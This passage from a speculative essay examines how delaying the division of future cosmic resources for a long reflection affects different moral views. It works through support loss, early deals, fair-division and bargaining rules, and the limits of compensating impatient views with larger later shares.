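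Bennett and colleagues think the original argument wrongly assumes that a computer must release its disorder into the background radiation, when the universe has many other places to put it. If an ideal engine connects a hot object to a cold one, the heat flowing between them can power the computer's erasures, and the cold object can absorb the disorder, until both reach the same temperature. This process doesn't involve the background radiation, so a civilisation gains nothing by postponing its computation.

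Waiting starts to help only once a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference. If its matter is then at temperature *T*_R and the background is at *T*, the number of bits it can erase is proportional to

*T*_R/*T* − 1 − ln(*T*_R/*T*)

This is about 0.3 when the matter is twice as hot as the background, and 992 when it is a thousand times as hot. A civilisation that used each small temperature difference as soon as it appeared would get almost nothing from further cooling, so it should wait at that stage.

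The rebuttal seems right about the universe as it is now. Bennett and colleagues identify the assumption that fails, and Sandberg confirmed that they had summarised his argument fairly. But they admit that their own model is crude and leaves out features of an expanding universe that could undermine both sides' conclusions. Ord adds that hardware may never work reliably at such low temperatures.

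Both papers still give a civilisation reason to take control of matter early, even if it uses that matter much later. A follower of the total view who accepts either paper could agree to a long delay before anyone uses the galaxies, but should object to a scheme that stops anyone from setting out to secure them.

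## Views whose support or bargaining position may weaken during the wait

Even a view that values later resources as much as present ones can lose from a delay, because it may have fewer followers by the time people divide the resources. This risk arises mainly under deferred division, since a movement that already owns its share keeps that share even if it loses followers.

### When shares follow support

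Suppose 20% of people hold a view in year 0, and an assembly will give each view a share of the reserve equal to its support on the date of release. If support has dropped to 5% by then, the view loses three quarters of what it would have received in year 0. It loses this much even if its holders value every date equally and the reserve stays intact.

On the ten-tranche schedule the loss depends on how quickly followers leave. Say support is 20% in year 0, 15% in year 100, 10% in year 1,000 and 5% on each of the seven later dates. The view's share of the whole is then

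(20% + 15% + 10% + 7 × 5%) / 10 = 8%

so a time-neutral view keeps 40% of what steady support would have brought it. A view that discounts at 1% a year hardly notices the difference. It keeps 12.8% of its share's value instead of 13.7%, because it had already written off the tranches in which its support is lowest. Patient views have the most to lose here.

In this example, the missing 12% of the stars goes to other views, so none are wasted. An assembly that decided by majority vote could do more damage. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that a majority could ban things it cares little about but a minority values highly. If a view had 5% support, its supporters might then own 5% of the stars but have no right to use them as they wanted.

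Nobody knows in advance which views will lose support. If a view with 20% support is equally likely to end up with 5% or 35%, its expected share is still 20%. Followers who value resources in strict proportion to their amount lose nothing in expectation. But if each doubling of their share matters equally to them, the gamble is as good as a guaranteed 13%, so the uncertainty alone is as bad for them as losing about a third of their share.

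### Whether reflection brings agreement

Losing support during the wait puts a moral view at a disadvantage if people still disagree when an assembly shares out the stars, and Forethought thinks they probably will. If everyone had come to hold the same moral view by then, the division would hardly matter, because every owner would do much the same with their share.

People today agree that health and wealth are good partly because both help with almost any goal. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can support the same hospitals. With far more powerful technology, the first might create lives of almost uninterrupted bliss and the second lives full of projects and desires. The agreement may also reflect how little anyone has thought about their moral views. Forethought compares moral reflection to two people walking from the same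 spot in slightly different directions, who are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

The essay then considers moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If realism is true, people might well discover those facts, but the facts could be so far from what anyone now wants that people would ignore them or avoid learning them. If realism is false, nothing outside people's own attitudes would lead them to agree. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians could easily disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently, and each might then regard the other's galaxies as mostly wasted.

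This is a persuasive case against expecting complete agreement, but it leaves room for much partial agreement. Some disputes are about facts or come from plain errors in reasoning, and Forethought accepts that advanced AI could help clear these up. A view that depends on a factual mistake is therefore likely to lose followers during the wait. Whether other views lose support depends largely on how people reflect.

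Somebody has to decide how much weight to give intuitions about particular cases relative to simple general principles. The present-claims view and the least-suffering view can both start from the case of a person being tortured in a nearby house. A method that gives more weight to simple principles might lead people towards minimising suffering everywhere, while one that gives more weight to their first reaction might leave them convinced that they owe something to this person in particular. The present-claims view could lose most of its support under the first method even if its followers had made no mistake that both sides would recognise. A religion that relies on revelation would face the same risk if the method allowed only evidence that outsiders accept.

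### Caring about a particular thing

Philosophers distinguish two ways of wanting to do good. Someone who wants to promote the good *de dicto* wants whatever is best, and would change their aim if they learned that something else was better. Someone who wants to promote it *de re* cares about a particular thing, such as relieving poverty or supporting a friend. They may believe that this thing is best, but that isn't why they care about it.

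Ana and Bruno are hypothetical members of a movement that wants to keep a tenth of the stars as untouched wilderness. Ana joined because she thinks wilderness is the most valuable use of a star, and Bruno because he loves wild places. A thousand years of excellent research then convinces most of the movement's later members that wilderness has little value, and support for the movement falls from 20% to 5%. Ana would consider the delay worthwhile because the stars have probably gone to a better use, while Bruno would see it as the loss of three quarters of the wilderness.

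Forethought suspects that most people are more like Bruno. They rarely act as if they were deeply ignorant about morality and eager to learn the truth, and even people who seek advice often want it only within limits. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, but seldom ask whether it is wrong. If that is right, most people hold their views for their own sake, and a long reflection threatens something they care about.

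Some of these people might protect themselves by refusing to reflect. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one reader asked what would stop a believer from telling an AI "keep me faithful to X". The reader expected at least one of the world's billions of believers to try this and others to copy them, partly to prove their loyalty. Another reader thought few people would be both that foresighted and that orthodox, and that a settlement would be unlikely to keep exactly the same dogma for more than a few hundred years.

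History supports the second reader's point about dogma, but past believers did not have an AI to correct them whenever they strayed. A rule that awards stars according to later support would give every movement a reason to use such an AI. A movement that encouraged its members to question everything would risk losing a share it could have kept by freezing their beliefs. The rule could therefore discourage the reflection that people had agreed to wait for.

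### Whether an idealised successor speaks for a person

An assembly could try to avoid this problem by ignoring what people believe on the release date and asking an AI to work out what each of them would want if they knew all the relevant facts and had thought about them for long enough. Some philosophers hold that something is valuable for a person because they would want it under these conditions.

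Deferring to a better-informed version of someone is attractive when that person has made a simple mistake. If Bruno wants to protect a planet because he thinks it is full of life, and it turns out to be bare rock, a better-informed Bruno speaks for him well enough. It is much less clear who speaks for him once he knows all the facts and still has to choose between conflicting values. He might come to prefer wilderness if he spent his first century of reflection outdoors, and mathematics if he spent it in a library. Both versions of him would be fully informed, and each would be sure he had understood something the other had missed.

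The assembly cannot tell from the facts alone which successor to trust. Bruno could choose a method of reflection himself, but he may be torn about that too, or choose badly. Asking which method he would choose after ideal reflection is circular, because the answer depends on how he reflects. The successor's approval of the method that produced him is not enough either, since a thoroughly brainwashed man may be grateful for the brainwashing.

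Even if every method led to the same successor, Bruno could refuse to accept him as a representative. Forethought gives the example of buying a birthday present for your partner. You may suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you would no longer see any reason to favour your partner over a stranger, but still want to buy the present. The essay suggests that many people would find their idealised selves undesirably alien. Explaining the arguments might not help if following them took abilities that the person lacks, much as a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE would have struggled to see why online privacy matters.

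A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion suggested a more modest role for the successor. An AI would predict what Bruno's future selves would do if they were trying to help him as he is now, and would act only where many simulated versions agreed. This would protect him from the strangest conclusions. But when the versions disagreed, the assembly would need some other way to decide how many stars Bruno's movement should get.

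### Whether a view that loses the argument has lost anything

Supporters of deferred division can reply that when a view loses followers through good reasoning, this is not unfair to the people who still hold it. If people had divided the galaxy a few centuries ago, defenders of slavery might have secured a large share. Hardly anyone today would say that later generations wronged those defenders by becoming persuaded that slavery was wrong, or that an early settlement should have protected them from that loss of support.

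The reply is especially strong if claims to resources belong to people and not to views. Suppose 100 people divide 100 stars equally. At first 20 of them hold a view, and later only five do. The number of stars directed by the view's supporters falls from 20 to five, but each person still directs one star, and the 15 who changed their minds use theirs as they now think best. This change wrongs no one, unless the view itself has a right to resources.

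But an assembly that counts a view's followers cannot tell from the count why others abandoned it. Forethought recounts that the Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under heavy pressure from the United States government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. Their disapproval is presumably sincere, and a count taken today would record it as an ordinary change of mind, although it began with coercion.

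A view can also lose influence without anyone changing their mind. People who care about the distant future may save more and have more children than people who don't, so over a long wait, people who share their views may come to hold more of the wealth and votes. Views that discount the future could dwindle as a result. Forethought notes that patient people can be selfish or badly mistaken, so their success would be poor evidence that they were right.

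Some of those who depend on a moral view have no vote. If the proportion of people who care about animals falls from 20% to 5%, the people who stopped caring still control their own share of future resources, but animals such as chickens lose most of their representation. So the argument that nobody loses when people change their minds fails for views whose followers claim resources on behalf of others.

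The reply refutes any general complaint about losing support, but only if people changed their minds freely and for good reasons. Whether they did becomes harder to check as the wait gets longer.

### Deals that people must make early or never

By waiting, a view's supporters can also lose the chance to protect it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers deals made before AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can). It argues that people can make some valuable deals only while they don't know how the future will turn out. Similarly, a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy against lightning, but only before lightning strikes.

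The main example involves the United States and China. Each has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage from advanced AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser would have 1. Both care about the order of magnitude of what they get, so going from 10 units to 100 is as good for them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. A logarithm describes this attitude, and the expected value of the race for each side is

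0.5 × log₁₀(10,000) + 0.5 × log₁₀(1) = 2 = log₁₀(100)

Each side therefore values the race only as much as a guaranteed 100 units. A deal to share the resources equally would give each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

This gain comes entirely from caution. A power that valued resources in proportion to their amount would value the race at 5,000.5 units and reject the deal. People whose moral views would be satisfied by a common-sense utopia in a few galaxies resemble the cautious powers, and would lose most if they could not secure a share in advance. Followers of the total view, who consider twice as many galaxies twice as valuable, would lose little or nothing in this example.

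Bold views can profit from early deals in other ways. In a second example from Forethought, Annie and Bob will each receive 100 units if the total available is large and 10 if it is small, with equal probability. Bob is cautious and Annie is not. He promises her 30 units if the total is large, and she promises him 8 if it is small. The deal raises her average holding from 55 units to 66. Bob's prospects were as good to him as a guaranteed 31.6 units, and the deal makes them as good as a guaranteed 35.5. If nobody can make such promises until the total is known, Annie loses more units than Bob.

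A period of reflection would most directly prevent deals about moral questions. For example, Ava and Ben will each have 50 units of resources. Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that the total view is correct, in which case each unit would do a hundred times as much good. Ben values resources equally either way. He agrees to give Ava all of his units if the total view turns out to be correct, and she agrees to give him 6 of hers if it doesn't. The expected good that Ava can do rises from 545 to about 1,040, and Ben's expected holding rises from 50 to 50.4. They would have to agree on a judge, perhaps a future AI model that both trusted, and sign before it gave its verdict, because afterwards one of them would have no reason to trade.

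Deferred division makes all these deals harder because nobody yet has a share to promise. Forethought doubts that courts in most common-law countries would enforce a promise to hand over income from a distribution that might never happen. Deferring only the delivery of shares avoids this problem and still gives people time to think about how to use what they own.

Settling ownership early also has drawbacks. It could make existing differences in wealth permanent, an outcome *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to. Forethought worries that people will reason poorly and sign deals they later regret, and suggests safeguards such as limiting how much of a future claim anyone can stake. It also recognises that an early deal between great powers must hold even when one of them could gain by breaking it. Possible solutions include growing at a similar pace so that neither side gets far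 ahead, or jointly building an AI-run force to enforce the terms. Forethought is unsure that any of this would work, though more hopeful than not.

### What each year of waiting costs

The two powers can lose from delay even before the race is over. As one side becomes the likely winner, it demands more to give up the race, which leaves less to share. The surplus in the table is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side gets just enough to make a deal as good for it as racing.

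| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least the weaker side would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

An equal split is acceptable to both sides as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning. Beyond that, any deal has to favour the stronger side.

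Forethought shows that waiting shrinks the surplus on average, even though the luck of a power that is already behind might turn. Suppose the stronger side has an 80% chance of winning, which leaves a surplus of 8,409 units, and next year's news is equally likely to change that chance to 70% or 90%. The surplus would then be 9,353 or 6,016 respectively, an average of about 7,685. Bad news for the weaker side reduces the surplus by more than good news increases it. If the two sides would always divide the surplus in the same proportions, the weaker side should want to settle immediately. The stronger side has some reason to hold out, but the weaker side can offer it a larger share to sign now, which would leave both better off than if they had waited.

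This proof assumes that both sides agree on the odds and calculate without error. Real governments often overestimate their chances, and two powers that each expected to win could see little reason to sign early.

Waiting can also weaken the bargaining position of people whose moral views call for as many resources as possible. Forethought observes that satisfying most people might take few resources if the bargaining happened now, because they mainly want things like comfort and security, which they can have enough of. Once they are enormously rich, their remaining wants may grow in proportion to what they own. Followers of the total view might obtain distant galaxies in exchange for very little today, when few others want them, but face billions of rivals for them after a long wait.

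### Renegotiating in stages

The powers could sign a temporary deal and renew it later. Forethought cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years partly because the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. The review provision may have made the treaty possible.

When a temporary deal expires, the new terms will favor whichever side has become stronger. Suppose two powers agree to share everything equally for 20 years, and by the end one of them has a 99% chance of winning a race. If they then divide the surplus equally, the stronger side gets about 9,560 units and the weaker about 440. At the outset neither knows which side it will be, so each values the temporary deal as much as a guaranteed 2,050 units. That is about twenty times as good as no deal, but less than half as good as a permanent promise of 5,000.

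That calculation assumes that the first agreement does not change how the powers behave. Forethought warns that when both sides know a deal will soon expire, they may race for the best position in the next round, and the deal may collapse early. Moral movements would have a similar incentive under deferred division. If an assembly reset every view's share at each release date, the ten-tranche schedule would include nine renegotiations. Before each one, the movements would have good reason to use their resources to win followers rather than to pursue the goals they wanted the stars for.

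## Whether early partial release treats these views fairly

An *early release* gives some views some resources before the general date. Any schedule that starts with a tranche in year 0 includes one, but its designers still have to decide how to divide each tranche among the views. They could give every view the same share of each tranche, or give urgent views more of the early tranches and less of the late ones.

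Suppose two views share 100 units of resources, and a trustee releases 50 now and 50 in a thousand years. One view is time-neutral and the other discounts at 1% a year. If each release is split equally, each view gets 25 units now and 25 later. This is worth 50 units on the time-neutral view but barely more than 25 on the discounting view, because at that rate 25 units in a thousand years are worth about a thousandth of a unit today.

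Now suppose the trustee gives the discounter 30 units at the start and nothing later. The time-neutral view gets the other 20 early units and all 50 late ones. Each view does better by its own standards, since the discounter has 30 instead of 25 and the time-neutral view has 70 instead of 50.

The trustee needed no extra resources to achieve this. Equal slices waste late units on a view that gives them little value, and early units on a view that values late ones just as much. The main losers are the discounting view's later followers, who will get nothing because earlier followers took everything.

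### What an equal share means

Under the *proportional share* standard from fair division theory, each of *n* equal claimants should get something worth at least 1/*n* of the whole by their own valuation. Giving each claimant an equal slice of every tranche always meets this standard, because 1/*n* of every tranche is worth 1/*n* of the total at any discount rate. This division is also *envy-free*, which means that nobody prefers someone else's allocation to their own.

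Yet the discounter still loses half of what an immediate 50 units would have been worth. The proportional standard doesn't count this loss because it measures a share against the whole as scheduled, and the delay has already reduced the value of that whole to the discounter from 100 to about 50. The 30–70 arrangement also passes both tests, so they can't be used to decide which design is fairer.

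The philosophers Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss a similar problem in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. They imagine a donor, Jane, who is torn between two moral theories. Under one, she should fund deworming pills for children abroad, and under the other, she should support local soup kitchens. They think she should divide her money in proportion to her confidence in each theory. To explain why, they treat the theories as two agents who each own a proportional share of the money and depart from that division only if both prefer a different one.

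When several such deals are possible, Kaczmarek and colleagues choose the one that maximises the product of the two gains, known as the Nash bargaining solution. Their theory is about one person's doubts, but the same calculation works for two movements. If equal slices are the starting point, and the discounter gets *x* early units and no late ones, the product is

(*x* − 25) × (50 − *x*)

This is largest when *x* is 37.5, and each view then gains 12.5. The method doesn't require a common unit of value, since multiplying one view's numbers by ten leaves the best *x* unchanged. A movement therefore can't get more by claiming that its cause is ten times as important as previously thought.

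Other rules give different answers. The table rounds off the tiny value that the discounter gives to late units.

| Rule | What the discounter receives | Value to the discounter | Value to the time-neutral view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal slices | 25 early, 25 late | 25 | 50 |
| Each view gets the same percentage of the whole, by its own valuation | 33.3 early | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Nash bargaining | 37.5 early | 37.5 | 62.5 |
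| Neither view loses by waiting | 50 early | 50 | 50 |

Under the last rule, the discounter gets the whole first tranche and followers of the time-neutral view get the whole second one. Both end up exactly as well off as if they had divided everything equally in year 0. If the aim is only to repair the harm done by delay, this is the best of the four rules. But followers of the time-neutral view can reasonably ask for some of the gain, which exists only because they are willing to wait.

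The outcome also depends on whether people settle all the tranches together. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a case from Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt in which Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to preventing extinction. One of her two theories gives more weight to the decision about money, and the other to the decision about killing. If the theories bargain over each decision separately, they have nothing to trade, and a coin toss settles each one. If they bargain over both at once, each prevails on the decision to which it gives more weight, so Jenny lets the two die and gives the money to preventing extinction.

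An assembly that controls only the first tranche has nothing to offer the time-neutral view in return for taking less than half of that tranche. It will presumably divide the tranche equally, and so will its successor a thousand years later. Kaczmarek and colleagues recommend bargaining over everything the decision-maker can decide at one time. This includes the whole schedule under deferred delivery, but may include only one tranche under deferred division. Deferring the division therefore tends to produce an equal split of each tranche, even when every view would prefer something else.

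### Things that only one party can hold at a time

People can get equal slices only if what they are sharing can be split. Brandl and Mackenzie (2025), in *Patience Ensures Fairness*, study cases where it can't, such as timeshare owners dividing the calendar and divorced parents arranging custody. Their model assigns each time slot in an endless sequence to one person, and nobody can pay the others or draw lots.

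Impatient people may have no fair way to take turns. If two people each think the first slot is worth 60% of the whole sequence, whoever misses it gets at most 40% of the value as they see it.

Brandl and Mackenzie measure patience by comparing each slot with everything that comes after it. Someone's preferences are *k-Kakeya* if all the later slots together are always worth at least *k* times the current one. If each slot is worth a constant fraction *δ* of the one before, *δ* must be at least *k*/(*k* + 1). Brandl and Mackenzie prove that *n* people can always find a proportional division if everyone's *k* is at least 2*n* − 3. For ten people, this guarantee requires a *k* of at least 17, or a *δ* of at least about 0.94. If *k* is below *n* − 1, there may be no proportional division, since the first slot alone could be worth more than 1/*n* to everybody. An envy-free division requires still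 more patience, and also requires that nobody prefers a later slot to an earlier one.

Their method builds one person's schedule at a time. The participants add slots to a basket in order. Before adding each slot, they check who would then value the basket at more than 1/*n*. If nobody would, they add the slot. If one person would, that person takes the basket, including the new slot, and leaves. If several would, the group saves the slot for a later round. If nobody has taken the basket by the end of the slots, it goes to the person who values it most. Those who remain think the basket was worth no more than 1/*n*, so they still have enough to share. Brandl and Mackenzie add a rule that holds some slots back in the early rounds, because otherwise the last few people might find the remaining slots too lumpy to divide.

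The length of each turn makes a great difference. For views that discount at 1% a year, the theorem guarantees a proportional division among up to 51 of them if turns last a year, but only six if turns last a decade. If turns last a century, the first turn is worth 63% of the total, so even two such views can't share fairly.

None of this applies to a tranche that people can split, because equal slices are proportional and envy-free however impatient everyone is. The theorem is relevant to indivisible things such as the only good launch site, the chair of an assembly, or command of the guards who protect the reserve, where short turns are much fairer than long ones.

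### People who exaggerate their urgency

If a trustee favours urgent views, people who hold other views have a reason to pretend that theirs are urgent. Ortoleva, Safonov and Yariv (2021), in *Who Cares More?*, study a similar problem in allocating public housing and medical appointments. Everyone needs one unit and wants it as soon as possible, but some people can wait more easily than others. Nobody can pay for an earlier date, and the planner wants to maximise total welfare.

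The best scheme often gives impatient people both the earliest and the latest dates and leaves the middle dates to patient people, though it sometimes puts the impatient first and the patient last. Suppose four movements will each receive one star cluster, and the clusters become available in years 0, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Two movements discount at 1% a year and the other two at 0.1%. The table gives the expected value of a cluster to each kind of movement, where a cluster in year 0 is worth 1.

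| Scheme | Impatient movement | Patient movement |
|---|---|---|
| All four draw lots for all the dates | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| The impatient draw lots for years 0 and 10,000, and the patient for years 100 and 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

Only one impatient movement can have the cluster in year 0, and the other has little left to lose once it has missed that date. It would lose 0.37 if the planner moved it from year 100 to year 10,000, while a patient movement moved from year 10,000 to year 100 would gain 0.90.

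This scheme also discourages lying. A patient movement that posed as impatient would have an even chance of getting a cluster in year 0 or in year 10,000. That is worth 0.50 to it, less than the 0.64 it gets by telling the truth. An impatient movement that posed as patient would get only 0.18. If the clusters can be split, the scheme doesn't need a lottery, because each impatient movement can take half of the first cluster and half of the last.

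Sometimes the prospect of a very late date isn't enough to deter patient people from posing as impatient. Ortoleva and colleagues show that the planner may then do best by giving some impatient people nothing, even when there are goods to spare. The impatient lose little, since they hardly valued the late goods, but the patient become less willing to pose as impatient. Patient people can still end up worse off than under equal slices. Withholding stars this way would be strange, because most movements could use another star cluster, whereas nobody in the model can use a second unit. A trustee could instead make honesty more attractive by giving the spare cluster to the patient movements.

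Ortoleva and colleagues call equal slices "inherently 'fair'" but prove that they never produce the highest total welfare. Moral views have no common unit in which to add up their welfare, so that result alone wouldn't settle much here. But they also show, without adding up welfare, that some other arrangement is always better for every group.

In the two-tranche example, a trustee who knows that there is one view of each kind could let each view's followers choose between 30 units now and a package of 20 now and 50 later. Suppose the followers of a fairly patient view value a late unit at nine tenths of an early one. The package is worth 65 early units to them, so they have no reason to claim urgency. If the choice were 50 now or 50 later, they would value the late units at only 45 and would claim urgency. Offering fewer total units to those who claim urgency therefore helps discourage false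 claims.

If the trustee relies on what each view's supporters report, the Nash rule gives supporters of an urgent view the opposite incentive, to seem patient. Suppose the discounter claims to count late units at 30% of early ones. Equal slices then appear to be worth 32.5 to the discounter instead of 25, so the trustee thinks the discounter needs more to make a deal worthwhile and gives it 41.25 early units instead of 37.5.

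### When patient and impatient views pay for the same thing

Movements might use some of their early resources for things that benefit everyone, such as research or asteroid defence. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity*, models two funders who care about the same shared good but differ in patience. Each has a fixed budget and decides when to spend it. In the simplest equilibrium, the impatient funder pays for everything at first, and the patient one takes over when the other has finished spending.

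The impatient funder benefits from moving first, because it can spend faster than it otherwise would, knowing that the patient funder will provide for later years. But the patient funder also gains a great deal from being free to wait, especially if it is small. If it controls one unit out of a hundred, spending it now raises current spending from 99 units to 100, while spending it after the other money has gone provides all the funding available at that time.

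Trammell finds that an unusually patient funder whose share of the total budget is close to zero would give up nearly all its money to escape a rule that forced it to spend early. He has in mind a bill that two US senators introduced in 2021 to speed up payments from donor-advised funds, accounts in which people set money aside for charity.

A release schedule should therefore let people save what they receive, where saving is physically possible. Otherwise, equal early shares could harm patient minorities rather than just being of little use to them. It may also be better to let individuals choose their dates than to have whole movements choose, because members of the same movement can differ in patience. Trammell cites a survey of donors in the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as they can. Of the 377 who answered a question about time preference, 44% said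 they had none, while 10% reported a rate of at least 5% a year.

### How large an early release must be

A view that always wants more resources and wants them now will lose out unless it gets its full share at the start. The first tranche can provide this if it is at least as large as the urgent views' combined shares of the total. In the two-tranche example, the first tranche and the discounter's share are both one half, so the discounter can avoid any loss. With ten views holding equal shares, a first tranche of one tenth could provide one urgent view's full share. If five of the ten were urgent, dividing that tranche among them would give each 2% of the total at the start instead of 10%, which is still twice the 1% each would get if all ten views split the tranche equally.

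Many views can be satisfied with far less. Relieving present suffering, as in the earlier example, may take 1% of the resources or less. Forethought imagines a world in which most people have fairly ordinary moral views and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach. Each group gets a future that it considers close to the best possible.

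The majority needs only one galaxy, which is one part in 20 billion of the reachable total by Ord's estimate. A first release of a tenth would be two billion times what it needs. The majority also needs the galaxy that people can reach soonest, while the utilitarians can wait for the others.

This division is very unequal when measured in galaxies, but it is fair by the proportional standard because the majority thinks the Milky Way contains nearly all the value it could ever want. The majority might think differently after a few centuries of wealth, so it would be unwise to make people give up every later claim because one galaxy seems like enough today.

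The same idea works with more than two regions. Earth and the nearest stars could go to people who want familiar lives with better health and no poverty. Regions farther out could go to people with stranger ambitions, such as filling galaxies with artificial minds in constant bliss. Suppose that 90% of all value lies in the near half of the resources according to one view, and in the far half according to another. Splitting both halves equally would give each view 50% of the value it could have had, while giving each view the half it prefers would give it 90%. Dividing space is also kinder than dividing time, because if people who want familiar lives had everything for the first million years and people with other views took over afterwards, somebody would eventually have to evict people from Earth.

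Layers don't help when people with different views want the same place. Someone who sees wild nature as vast, endless suffering and someone who would find a fully managed planet unbearable can't both get what they want on Earth, and neither can two religions that claim the same hill. People who worry about suffering in nature usually care about its total amount, so they may accept giving up Earth in return for influence over distant galaxies. But followers of the least-suffering view also care how others use their shares, so no allocation of territory would completely satisfy them.

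People with unusual ideals aren't necessarily patient. One person might want a mechanical body and a flat in Rome, while another might want billions of ordinary families in another supercluster. The layers should depend on where and when people need resources, regardless of how unusual their plans are.

The outer region would still have many claimants. Forethought doubts that views that value resources without limit and don't discount the future can gain much from compromising with each other. People with similar concerns can be harder to reconcile than people with different ones. Two believers who think worship is supremely important, but worship different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Releasing nearby resources early can satisfy people who want a good life soon, but it does little to settle disputes over the remaining galaxies. It also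 depends on people reaching an agreement, and a war over the solar system would more likely end with one winner taking every layer.

### Lasting power, multiplying exceptions and costly demands

Urgent views mostly need nearby resources, which also bring power. Forethought lists the ability to grab unowned resources in the solar system as one reason space governance matters. Some people therefore worry that an early release would give its recipients permanent control. A reader of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* cites an economic argument that an actor who starts with more than half of all resources and doesn't trade will gain an ever larger share of world output. Another thinks that whoever first starts building a Dyson swarm, a vast array of solar collectors around the Sun, could well gain a decisive advantage. A commenter on the same post is more sceptical, citing the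 difficulty of sending power and data between planets and the constant damage from radiation.

The two-tranche example does carry this danger, because any improvement on equal slices gives the discounter more than half of the early units. With ten views, a trustee could easily keep each view's share far below half. People who truly discount the future are also unlikely to amass power, because that requires investing resources and they want to use theirs soon. Trammell describes earlier economic models in which wealth eventually becomes concentrated among the most patient people. Giving early slices to people with patient views could therefore be more dangerous than giving them to people with urgent ones, which is an argument against equal slices. The worst case is a patient movement that pretends to be urgent and then invests everything it receives. A trustee could guard against this by supplying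 medicine, habitats and energy for stated purposes, and withholding control over territory or heavy industry.

Early settlers may also leave before anyone has worked out the rules they should follow. A reader in the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the scenario's space supplement as saying that defining torture and slavery precisely might take "non-trivial reflection by advanced ASI" (artificial superintelligence). This is a good reason to keep the first release close to home, where people can still correct a badly written rule, and to start with uses that people can judge without a theory of consciousness.

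Others object that exceptions would multiply. If discounters can have their resources early, so can people who are ill, people who are old, and any church that expects the world to end on a particular date. This would be a serious problem if people got early resources on top of their later ones, but much less so if they had to give up later resources to get them.

Suppose ten views share the two tranches, and equal slices would give each view five units now and five later. The trustee offers any view six units now in exchange for everything else. If three views accept, they use 18 early units and the other seven receive an average of 11.7 units. If eight accept, the remaining two get 26 each. The trustee can't meet demand only if nine or ten views want the offer, because they would need more than the 50 early units available. The trustee can then go back to equal slices, which leaves no view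 worse off than if no exceptions had been allowed.

A third objection, which philosophers call the problem of expensive tastes, is that nobody deserves extra resources just because they are hard to satisfy. Someone who can enjoy only vintage champagne has no right to a bigger income than someone who is happy with beer. This objection succeeds against a claim to early resources on top of a full share of the later ones, but not against the discounter in the first example, who gets 30 units while the time-neutral view gets 70.

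The comparison with tastes is also misleading when the urgent need is someone else's. A follower of the present-claims view wants early resources for people in pain, who would need treatment just as much if nobody held the view.

### Why no schedule is neutral

If the trustee divided everything in year 0, people with patient views could save their shares and people with urgent ones could start using theirs at once. This would still burden people who want humanity to think first, because they could leave their own galaxies untouched but couldn't undo what others had done with theirs. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours warns in *Space governance* that if different groups rush to settle space independently, it could become far more difficult for humanity to agree on a period of reflection.

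Suppose the discounter shares the 100 units with followers of a reflective view, who expect a thousand years of thought to double the good each unit does, whoever owns it. They save everything they receive until the thousand years have passed, while the discounter uses early units immediately. The table gives the value of three schedules by each view's own standards.

| Schedule | Value to the discounter | Value to the reflective view |
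|---|---|---|
| Each view gets 50 units now | 50 | 150 |
| The discounter gets 30 units now, and the reflective view gets the rest | 30 | 170 |
| Each view gets 50 units in a thousand years | Almost 0 | 200 |

Immediate division deprives the reflective view of a quarter of what it could have had, and a complete wait deprives the discounter of nearly everything. With early release, both lose something. Giving everyone the same dates would not make the schedule neutral, because the effect of a date depends on what people want to do before it arrives.

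It is also hard to say which of these schedules should count as the baseline. Someone who starts from immediate division will think the discounter is getting back part of what the trustee withheld, while someone who starts from a complete wait will see the same 30 units as a favour that disadvantages everyone who wanted more time to think.

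## Whether a larger later share or a trade can compensate

If the designers of a schedule refuse to favour urgent views with early resources, they could still try to compensate for the delay. They could give those views a larger share when the resources are divided, or let the people who hold them sell their later claims to others who don't mind waiting.

### The limit on a larger later share

Take a view that is entitled to a fraction *s* of the resources and would have used them in year 0. If it has to wait *T* years and discounts at rate *r*, each unit it eventually receives is worth only e^(−*rT*) units today. To be no worse off, it needs a later share of

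*s* × e^(*rT*)

Nobody can receive more than everything, so this share can't exceed 1. The longest delay that a larger share can make good is therefore

*T* = ln(1/*s*) / *r*

For a view entitled to a quarter of the resources now, receiving all of them later can make up for a delay of at most about 139 years at a discount rate of 1% a year, or 46 years at 3%.

| Original share | Limit at 3% a year | Limit at 1% a year | Limit at 0.1% a year |
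|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 23 years | 69 years | 693 years |
| One quarter | 46 years | 139 years | 1,386 years |
| One tenth | 77 years | 230 years | 2,303 years |
| One hundredth | 154 years | 461 years | 4,605 years |

A larger later share can compensate a small view for a longer delay, because a small share has more room to grow. But if several views are urgent, *s* has to be their combined share. When five of ten equal views discount at 1% a year, the limit is 69 years, compared with 230 years if only one did.

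People who hold the other views would object long before the limit. To make up for a delay of 100 years at a 1% discount rate, a quarter share would have to grow to 68%, which would leave everyone else with 32% instead of 75%. Compensating people who discount the future with a larger later share takes so much from everyone else because it gives them the resources they value least, unlike the early release in the two-tranche example.

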